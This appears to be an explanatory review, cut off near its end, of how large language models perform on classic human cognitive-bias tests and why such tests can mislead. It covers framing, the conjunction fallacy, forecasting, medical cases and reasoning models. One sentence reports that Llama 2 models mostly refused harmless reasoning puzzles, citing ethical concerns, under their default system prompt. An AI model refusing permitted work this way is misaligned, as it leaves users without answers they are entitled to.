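# Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: How They Differ from Human Biases and Why Tests Made for People Can Mislead

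## What a cognitive bias is, in people and in language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated norm, such as the rules of probability. Psychologists have collected examples in people since the early 1970s. More recently, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have found systematic errors, some like people's and some not. These errors matter in practice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) note in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that banks and financial technology firms are bringing these models into customer service, financial advice and risk assessment.

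The term "cognitive bias" can be applied to software without assuming that a program thinks. It can mean just that a system falls short of the best possible performance in a systematic way. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use it in this sense in *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds.

### Two norms

Many of the standard tests come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work is known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. A heuristic is a shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one and leads to predictable errors. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of guessing a child's future profession. People look at how closely the child fits the stereotype of, say, an actor, and give too little weight to how few people become actors.

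Calling an answer biased requires a norm to compare it with, and the programme took two from economics. For choices the norm is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. If u(x) is how much a person values ending up with wealth x, the value of an option is the sum of u over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A rational chooser takes the option with the largest sum. The norm doesn't specify the shape of u, so a cautious person and a reckless one can both satisfy it, as long as each chooses consistently.

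The norm for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) gives an example. One person in ten has a disease. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of the people who do not. Among 100 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 90 who do not have it, 9 also test positive. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 9/(9 + 9), or 50%. Most people get this wrong when the problem is stated in probabilities, and a common wrong answer is 90%, the detection rate.

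Questions about what the respondent would choose are preference tasks, and questions about what is true or probable, like the one about the disease, are belief tasks.

### The paired gambles

Two questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on risky choice show how preferences can break the norm. In one, the respondent receives 1,000 on top of whatever they own, then chooses between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. In the other, the respondent receives 2,000, then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000.

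| Money received first | Final position with the sure option | Final position with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 up | 2,000 up or 1,000 up, equally likely |
| 2,000 | 1,500 up | 2,000 up or 1,000 up, equally likely |

If W is the respondent's wealth beforehand, the sure option is worth u(W + 1,500) in both questions, and the gamble is worth ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000) in both. Someone who prefers the sure option in one question must therefore prefer it in the other, whatever the shape of u. But most people took the sure 500 when the outcomes were described as gains and the gamble when they were described as losses.

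Kahneman and Tversky put the two questions to separate groups, so they did not watch any one person switch. Comparing the groups was enough, because if everybody had judged the options by final wealth, about the same share of each group would have taken the sure option.

Kahneman and Tversky's (1984) explanation is that people normally think of fairly small outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, rather than as states of total wealth. They therefore leave the money received at the start out of the comparison and see a gain in one question and a loss in the other. People tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

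Detecting the bias requires comparing both of a person's answers, because neither choice is a mistake in itself. Someone who takes the sure option both times satisfies the norm, as does someone who gambles both times.

### The Linda problem

The best-known belief task is about a fictitious woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

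That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols, P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F). The last term is never negative, so P(T and F) ≤ P(T). This mistake is usually called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to a heuristic they called representativeness, in which people judge how well Linda resembles each description and report that resemblance as a probability. When different students ranked a longer list of statements about Linda, some by probability and some by resemblance, the two sets of average ranks had a correlation of 0.98.

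Much of the 1983 paper tests whether the effect can be eliminated. Students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", so Tversky and Kahneman had 119 others rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason for that reading. Even then, 82% rated the conjunction higher. When the wording was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% made the error, and 56% did when asked which statement to bet on for $10. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the figure fell to 36%. Because the error rate varies with the format, the wording and the people tested, the Linda problem has no single human error rate for a language model to match.

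### Are these really errors?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed much of this since the 1990s, partly because of how people understand the word "probability". In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as used in the Linda problem, to someone who did not know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the rest were closer to "possibility" or "conceivability". These interpretations are reasonable because people assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely about sets and subsets.

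The error rate drops steeply when the question asks for numbers, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Across the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the median error rate was 17% with frequency estimates and 87% with probability rankings. They attribute somewhat less than half of that gap to asking for an estimate instead of a ranking, and the rest to the word "probability".

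So wording explains a good deal of the Linda result, though probably not all of it. The $10 bet did not mention probability, yet more than half of the students chose the statement that could never win more often than the other. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with coloured faces. With real money at stake, 65% chose a six-roll sequence although they could have chosen the same sequence without its first roll, which would win whenever the longer one did.

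Gigerenzer also complains that researchers often pick the wrong norm. Most people think that heads-heads-tails is a likelier run of coin tosses than heads-heads-heads. In exactly three tosses the two are equally likely, and textbooks list the intuition as a fallacy. But in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences, and heads-heads-heads in only 3. People usually meet short runs inside longer ones, so the intuition suits their experience. Gigerenzer adds that reviewers who searched hundreds of studies found little sign that the supposed biases harm people's finances, health or happiness, though he grants that this lack of evidence does not show the biases are harmless.

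Expected utility has its own limits as a norm. In *The rationality wars*, a memoir of the dispute in which he took part, Gigerenzer (2024) recalls that Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of subjective expected utility its axioms, thought it applied only where a person knows every possible outcome in advance. This would exclude decisions such as launching a new product. But the paired gambles meet Savage's condition because the questions state every outcome and its probability, so this objection does little to defend the usual answers to them.

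Other researchers accept that people err, but treat biased judgements as a rational use of limited time, memory and attention. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, a 2024 paper, describes this approach. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave people puzzles under different time limits and found that, as the limits tightened, people gradually fell back on choice patterns they had already learned.

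Machines work under different limits from people. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human thinking to people's short lives, the fixed capacity of a single brain and the inability to copy its contents into another. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion pieces of text, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. If a human bias exists because it saves effort, there is no obvious reason for a model to share it. If a model does share it, the cause may be different, such as imitation of the people who wrote its training text.

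### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Grzankowski and colleagues, "strawberry" may be split into "str", "aw" and "berry". For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. It learns to do this in training by predicting the next token of an existing text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Training repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

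The result is a program that continues documents. It may well follow a question with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore add post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In one common method, people compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, anything said earlier in the conversation and often a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer. These instructions can determine the outcome of an experiment. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve reasoning tasks to seven models. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 mostly declined to answer, citing ethical concerns, when used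 with their default system prompt about being helpful, safe and honest. They answered after the researchers removed that system prompt.

The program writes a reply by drawing one token at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text and computing the next set of probabilities. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3 as the first token of its reply to a two-option question, it will answer "A" in about seven of ten fresh conversations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before answering, and an early difference in that reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. Because answers can vary, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each model every task ten times, whereas a psychologist would ask a person once.

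### Bias, noise and prejudice

Random variation of this sort, called noise, is easy to mistake for bias. Suppose that a model takes the sure option 60% of the time in both of the paired questions, so the switch from gains to losses has no effect on it. An experimenter who asks each question once still has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of seeing the human pattern, the sure option with gains and the gamble with losses, and a 24% chance of seeing the opposite. Only the rates over many repetitions show whether the wording matters. Gigerenzer argues that researchers have made the same mistake with people. Noisy guesses about how many Americans die of various causes looked like a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers, but when other researchers repeated the study and plotted the data the other way round, the opposite tendency seemed to appear.

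In public debate, "AI bias" usually means prejudice against social groups. Bowen and others, cited by Bini and colleagues, found strong racial bias when language models assessed mortgage applications. A model is prejudiced if it rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. Cognitive bias can affect applicants from any group. For example, a model might reject an applicant with a "5% risk of default" but accept one with a "95% chance of repaying", although the risk is the same. The two kinds of bias can overlap, since the Linda problem relies on a stereotype of feminists.

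### Comparing a model with people

Scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide what kind of mistake a model makes. Bini and colleagues sort answers into correct answers, human-like errors and non-human-like errors. Human-like errors are the wrong answers that most people give to the same question, and non-human-like errors are all other wrong answers. On the disease question, 50% is correct, 90% is a human-like error and 3% would be a non-human-like error. For the paired gambles, the scorer has to look at both answers together. Choosing two sure options or two gambles is consistent with the norm. Choosing the sure gain and then the risky loss is the human-like error, while choosing the risky gain and then the sure loss is the non-human-like error.

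The scheme works badly when a question has only two answers. On the short form of the Linda problem, the only wrong answer is the one people tend to give, so a program that flipped a coin would make human-like errors half the time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi address this by also reading the model's stated reasoning. In one of their tasks, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three, but people tend to think that it makes no difference. A small Llama 2 model also answered that it made no difference, but explained that staying would lose and switching would win. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted the answer as non-human-like, even though its conclusion was human-like, because the reasoning didn't match any ordinary human mistake.

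Sorting single answers also doesn't show how strong a tendency is. Measuring that requires comparing rates. A model can lack a bias that people have, show it more strongly or more weakly, show it in reverse, or have a bias that people lack. The invented figures below show what each case might look like on the paired gambles.

| Respondent | Takes the sure option, gains | Takes the sure option, losses |
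|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% |
| Model with no bias | 70% | 70% |
| Model with a stronger bias | 98% | 5% |
| Model with a weaker bias | 65% | 55% |
| Model with a reversed bias | 30% | 75% |
| Model with a bias people lack | 95% if listed first, 45% if second | 95% if listed first, 45% if second |

The last model's answers don't depend on whether the question is about gains or losses, but it tends to choose whichever option comes first. Order can affect people too, but when Tversky and Kahneman reversed the two statements about Linda for half of their students, it made no difference. An experimenter who varied the order evenly and looked only at the averages would find that the model chose the sure option 70% of the time in both questions, and would conclude that it was unbiased. An experimenter who happened to list the sure option first in the gains question and second in the losses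 question would find 95% and 45%, and would report a human-like bias that the model does not have.

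## How language models answer the classic bias tests

In one of the earliest studies, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychological experiments on decision-making, causal reasoning and other abilities. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who review the early work, report that GPT-3 did as well as people or better, but that small changes in wording could make it do much worse, probably because its training data included the original problems.

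Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave a series of OpenAI models of increasing size the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The smaller models mostly gave wrong answers that people would not give. Larger ones mostly gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 answered the great majority of the puzzles correctly. On these puzzles, human-like errors became common as models improved, then became rare as they improved further.

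Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found more varied errors when they tested seven models from 2023. They used nine classic tasks, including the Linda and Monty Hall problems, and three reworded versions that people find easier. They gave each model all twelve tasks ten times, for a total of 120 runs per model.

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
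|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-3.5 made human-like errors more often than any other model, but most of its errors were not human-like. One task was to choose which of four letters to turn over to check a rule about postage to the United States. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, worked out that it should turn over letters 3 and 4, but then answered only letter 4.

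Many of the other errors were failures of arithmetic or logic. All seven models did worse on tasks that needed calculation, and the two smaller Llama 2 models never solved one of those by sound reasoning. The easier wordings, which help people, raised the models' scores on only one of three tasks, and even there Llama 2 did not benefit. These results are compatible with those of Hagendorff and colleagues if the twelve tasks were harder than the puzzles, because a model that fails at the calculation can give a wrong answer other than the tempting one.

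### Preference tasks and belief tasks

The puzzles that Hagendorff and colleagues used all have right answers. Bini and colleagues also asked models about their preferences, and newer models answered those questions more like people than older models did.

The study tested a large model, a smaller version of it and an older predecessor from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The latest draft of the paper dates from January 2026, but the models came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results describe models that are no longer current. Each of the twelve models answered six preference questions and ten belief questions, 100 times per question, at a temperature of 0.5.

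The first preference question was the paired gambles. Unlike Kahneman and Tversky, Bini and colleagues gave both halves to the same respondent. They put the halves in one prompt and instructed the model to treat them as separate scenarios, so a model that switched could see both halves when it answered. The table gives the results for the four large models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of rational answers and the second is the percentage of human-like errors. Any remainder is non-human-like errors.

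| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk with gains, seeking it with losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Weighing losses more than equal gains | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Judging a choice apart from its wider context | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
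| Preferring known odds to unknown odds | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Being impatient about the near future but not the distant future | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro made human-like errors in most of its answers to five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. All four models avoided the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a streak of heads makes tails more likely, in every run.

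The contrast was greater in newer and larger models. The large models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give the human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give the rational answer to a belief question. Compared with the smaller versions, they were 24 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally and 33 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. They also gave more human-like answers to preference questions than the smaller versions did, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings is partly responsible for the human-like preferences.

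The evidence about generations is stronger than that about size. Of the four companies, only Meta had published the sizes of the models in question. Bini and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o is also newer.

The small number of questions is a bigger limitation. We can learn from a hundred runs how consistently a model answers one question, but little about how it would answer another on the same bias. Three of the belief questions tested whether the model neglects sample size, for example by ignoring the fact that small samples produce extreme results more often than large ones. GPT-4 answered two of them correctly every time and the third wrongly every time. Llama 3 70B was always right on the third and always wrong on one of the other two. With only one of the three questions, Bini and colleagues would have drawn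 a different conclusion about at least one of these models.

### Forecasts and stock charts

Two more experiments tested whether the same pattern appears in tasks closer to financial work. Both required the models to read charts, which only six of the twelve could do.

The first came from Afrouzi and others, who had used it to study how people forecast. A computer generates a series of numbers by the rule

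x<sub>t</sub> = μ + ρx<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

where ε<sub>t</sub> is a random shock and μ is a constant, here zero. The number ρ is the persistence of the series. If ρ is 0, the latest number is no help in predicting the next one, and if ρ is 1, the best guess is that the next number will equal the latest. In between, the best forecast is ρ times the latest number. If persistence is 0.2 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast is 10.

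A forecaster's answers therefore show how much persistence they perceive. Someone who sees 50 and predicts 30 behaves as if ρ were 0.6. People tend to perceive too much persistence, especially when there is little of it. Bini and colleagues showed each model a chart of 40 numbers, asked for forecasts, added the next number to the chart and asked again, for five rounds. They did this for 100 series at each of six levels of persistence from 0 to 1.

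When GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast one step ahead, their forecasts implied roughly the true persistence. Forecasts from the smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much persistence, as people's forecasts do.

But the large models lost their advantage when the task changed. The best forecast five steps ahead is ρ<sup>5</sup> times the latest number, or about 4 when the persistence ρ is 0.6 and the latest number is 50. When forecasting that far ahead, the large models made the same error as people. They made it even one step ahead when Bini and colleagues told them the form of the equation, which should have helped. The same information had made no difference to people. So the description "rational on belief tasks" held for these models only on some versions of a task.

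The second experiment, which Bose and others had designed for people, used price charts of 1,000 real stocks. The respondent has 1,000 units of money and decides how much to invest in the stock for a year, with the rest going into a safe bank account. People invest more when the days that stand out on the chart had good returns. Bose and others used an algorithm to estimate how much visual attention each day's return attracts.

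Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended more on this eye-catching quality, which would match the results on preference questions, but their regression results support a weaker claim. The estimated effect of eye-catching returns on investment was zero or negative in the smaller models and higher in the larger ones, although the increase for GPT was not statistically significant. Adding the estimates together gives a clearly positive effect, like people's, only for Claude 3 Opus. The totals for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are closer to the human pattern than the smaller models' estimates, but still slightly below zero.

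It is also debatable whether this is a preference task, because how much someone invests depends on both what they expect the stock to do and how they feel about risk. The chart could affect either.

### Telling a model to be rational

If a model has learned both human habits and the theory of rational choice, an instruction might be enough to make it use the theory. Bini and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions across all twelve models. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

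Bini and colleagues also tested more detailed help on the three questions about risky choice that come from Kahneman and Tversky's theory. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility worked no better than the single sentence. When they tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like errors rose by about 20.

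Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The answer format may also have contributed. It required each model to write its choice first, then its confidence and a short explanation. Because a language model produces text in order, a model that followed this format gave its choice before writing any reasoning, so a procedure for working out the answer was of limited use.

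### Forty-five models and eight biases

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested many more models on many more questions. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases and had a program fill in details such as names and numbers to make 5,500 versions. In one scenario, the user has to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second description sounds more favourable. Each version was tested with prompts at five levels of detail, and the 45 models produced almost 2.9 million answers.

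The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5 comes in seven published sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so it shows the effect of size more clearly than the comparison by Bini and colleagues.

| Qwen2.5 model, billions of parameters | Biased answers |
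|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 40.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% |
| 14 | 33.7% |
| 32 | 30.6% |
| 72 | 30.6% |

The improvement stops at 32 billion parameters, and Knipper and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off in the other families. Some of the early gain probably reflects better comprehension rather than less bias, since random guessing also produces many biased answers. But guessing can't explain all of the high bias scores, because Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, gave the biased answer to 84% of the framing questions.

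More detailed prompts, some of which told the model to be objective and accurate, lowered the average share of biased answers from 39.0% to 34.5%. Bini and colleagues got about the same improvement with their sentence about rational investors. Added detail helped most with availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. But it increased overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain) from 33.3% of answers with the least detailed prompts to 47.7% at the third level of detail.

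Knipper and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people, so their results cannot show whether models are more or less biased than humans. Some of their criteria for what counts as biased are also doubtful. One example introduces an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count "the one in dress trousers" as biased because, they say, either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls to work more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule the clothes are evidence, and that answer is the better guess. Questions like this may help explain why even GPT-4.1, one of the two best models overall, gave the biased answer to 47% of the questions about stereotypes but to only 1% of those about confirmation bias.

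### Bias in medical advice

Doctors have taken many bias tests, so medicine is a good field for comparing models with people directly. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (NEJM AI), Wang and Redelmeier (2024) wrote clinical cases to test for ten biases. Each case had two versions that should have led to the same recommendation. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that the models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location.

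GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. In a lung cancer case, it recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent mortality rates. This 63-point gap was larger than the 34-point gap found among doctors in earlier research. When a case opened with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis, but only 26% of the time when the case opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. It judged the same emergency treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient later died and in none if the patient recovered.

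The exception was a question about a positive screening test, similar to the disease problem that most people get wrong. GPT-4 correctly accounted for false positives about 94% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare.

Wang and Redelmeier conclude that the biases were generally larger than those of practising clinicians. Part of the difference may come from how little a model's answers vary. If 60% of doctors recommended surgery after reading one description and 40% after reading the other, the gap would be 20 points. A model that always gave the majority answer would show a gap of 100 points, even though its recommendation would match that of most doctors in both cases. The 500 roles added little variety, since the imaginary clinician's characteristics barely affected the size of the biases. Advice that depends this heavily on wording is still unreliable for a patient, whether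 or not the model has a stronger underlying bias than a doctor.

The second model in the study, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was biased in other ways. Petrova reports that it showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case. In a case about giving in to pressure, it was less likely to order a test that someone had requested, the opposite of the usual human response. The finding that models are more biased than doctors therefore applies mainly to GPT-4.

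These results also complicate the split between preferences and beliefs. Choosing between surgery and other treatment is partly a matter of preference, but listing possible diagnoses is a belief task, and GPT-4 did it badly. The screening question also differs from the other cases in that its answer can be calculated with a well-known formula. Most of the belief questions that Bini and colleagues used are also standard textbook problems. Some of the large models had more trouble with two that are not. Claude 3 Opus was swayed by an irrelevant starting number in 57% of runs, and GPT-4 was too sure of its general knowledge in 49%. Perhaps these models did well whenever they recognised a calculation, and belief tasks contain more calculations than preference tasks do.

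### Patterns in random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested models' beliefs with a task that has no textbook solution. The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people suppose there is more order in the world than they find. Ishikawa and colleagues showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked for one sentence explaining the regularity. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time. Some followed such a rule except for one number that was off by one, and others were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49.

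All five models explained every series that rose by equal steps. With the random series, an answer counted as a success if it said the series was random or gave a rule that fitted the numbers. The average success rate was 26.8%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 52%, and Llama 3.3 never succeeded. Both o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini gave some false rules based on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

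The wording of the request accounts for much of this. "Please explain the regularity" implies that there is one, just as the description of Linda implies that her personality matters. When Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity, average success on random series rose to 78.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that did not improve, scoring 31% before the change and 30% after.

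An assumption in the question cannot explain all of the models' failures. When a series broke its rule by one digit, average success stayed between 45% and 54% even after the prompt was changed, and many of the models' explanations still did not fit the numbers. Ishikawa and colleagues also used o3 to judge the answers, including its own. It accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about random series, so it had given many explanations that it could identify as wrong when asked to check them.

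Ishikawa and colleagues see this as the failing Bacon described, but they did not test people. A person who could not find a rule in 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 might also invent one to please the experimenter, or might give up.

### Reasoning models

On the number series, the three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, did better than the other two models but still often invented patterns. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Psychologists often attribute human biases to quick, intuitive thinking, so it seems natural to expect these models to be less biased.

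Knipper and colleagues' results allow closer comparisons, because some reasoning models are retrained versions of ordinary ones. These comparisons show that reasoning training can reduce bias but does not do so reliably. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, 32 billion parameters. On framing questions the share fell from 39.8% to 18.2%, and on questions about stereotypes from 59.9% to 41.3%. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model gave biased answers 26.2% of the time, almost the same as the 26.0% for Llama 3.3 at that size.

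Reasoning has not reliably removed bias in medical studies either. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, a 2025 paper, compared two models with their reasoning versions on medical questions and found that reasoning did not protect them from bias. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios that 2,507 physicians had also answered. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its answers had become inflexible. The researchers measured flexibility by entropy, which is zero when a respondent always gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out.

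This kind of inflexibility can make a bias disappear from the results. A model that recommends surgery in every run, however the statistics are framed, has no framing effect, so it counts as an improvement in consistency. But these scenarios were close calls on which competent doctors disagree, and the models' recommendations differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. A hospital that relied on such a model would replace a range of medical opinion with a single view, and the lack of a framing effect would not show that the view was good.

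The newest models named in these studies date from 2025, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for the models in use at the end of 2026.

### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is over the effect of model size. Bini and colleagues found that larger models made less rational choices about risk, while Knipper and colleagues found the reverse. In the latter study, biased answers to questions about risky choice fell from 59.0% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 37.4% in the largest. The two groups used different standards for judging choices. In one example, Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to take a sure 100 coins over a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50, which is worth 150 coins on average (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50).

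Expected utility allows that choice because it permits caution. Bini and colleagues require caution in the paired gambles. They count only choosing the sure option both times as rational, and they class choosing the gamble both times with the non-human-like errors, although expected utility allows that too. A model that always chose the option with the higher average winnings would look unbiased to Knipper and colleagues. The paired gambles would not test it in the same way, because the sure option and the gamble have equal averages. The two findings about size can both be true, because one concerns how often models pass up a higher average and the other how consistent they are when the description changes.

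Studies also disagree about GPT-4's errors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that most were non-human-like, while Bini and colleagues found such errors on only one of sixteen questions. The two studies scored responses differently. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi judged the reasoning as well as the answer, so a slip in the reasoning could make an error count as non-human-like. Bini and colleagues classified only the choice, often from just two or three options, which left little room for wrong answers other than the one people tend to give.

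The format of a test also affects how large a bias appears. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, a 2024 paper, reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 5.1% when biasing remarks were added to medical exam questions. The fall was 14.0% for remarks suggesting that others agreed with a particular answer and 0.2% for those designed to produce confirmation bias. These effects are much smaller than the 63-point framing gap that Wang and Redelmeier found in the same model. An exam question has one correct answer, so a model that can identify the answer has a basis for ignoring the remark. In the lung cancer case both treatments were defensible, which left more room for the wording to affect the choice.

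Test designers often choose such cases because they are likely to produce an error. In an editorial summarised in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan (2026) point out that finding a bias this way shows that it can occur, but not how often it occurs in a clinic. The same caution applies to the other percentages. A figure such as 57.3% describes a particular set of questions, and the same model would score differently on a set with more traps or more obvious ones.

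## Where model biases come from

A model can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason. Researchers can find what triggers a bias by changing the prompt, but to learn where the bias comes from, they usually have to change the model's architecture, training text or post-training and see whether the bias changes too. Experiments that change the model are rarer because training a large model is expensive and few developers publish the data they used, so many explanations of model biases are still conjectures.

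### Text prediction

Language models learn by predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected them to do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

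Some of the errors turned an unlikely message into a likely one. One test sentence contained the phrase "a bridge of their owl", and models wrote "own" instead of "owl". Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose that the coded letters, as far as the model has worked them out, favour "owl" by 10 to 1, but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The combined odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of "own". This reasoning would be right for smudged handwriting, but it is a mistake with a cipher because the coded letters determine the message.

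Familiarity with a task also affects accuracy. In internet text, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common than ciphers that shift each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

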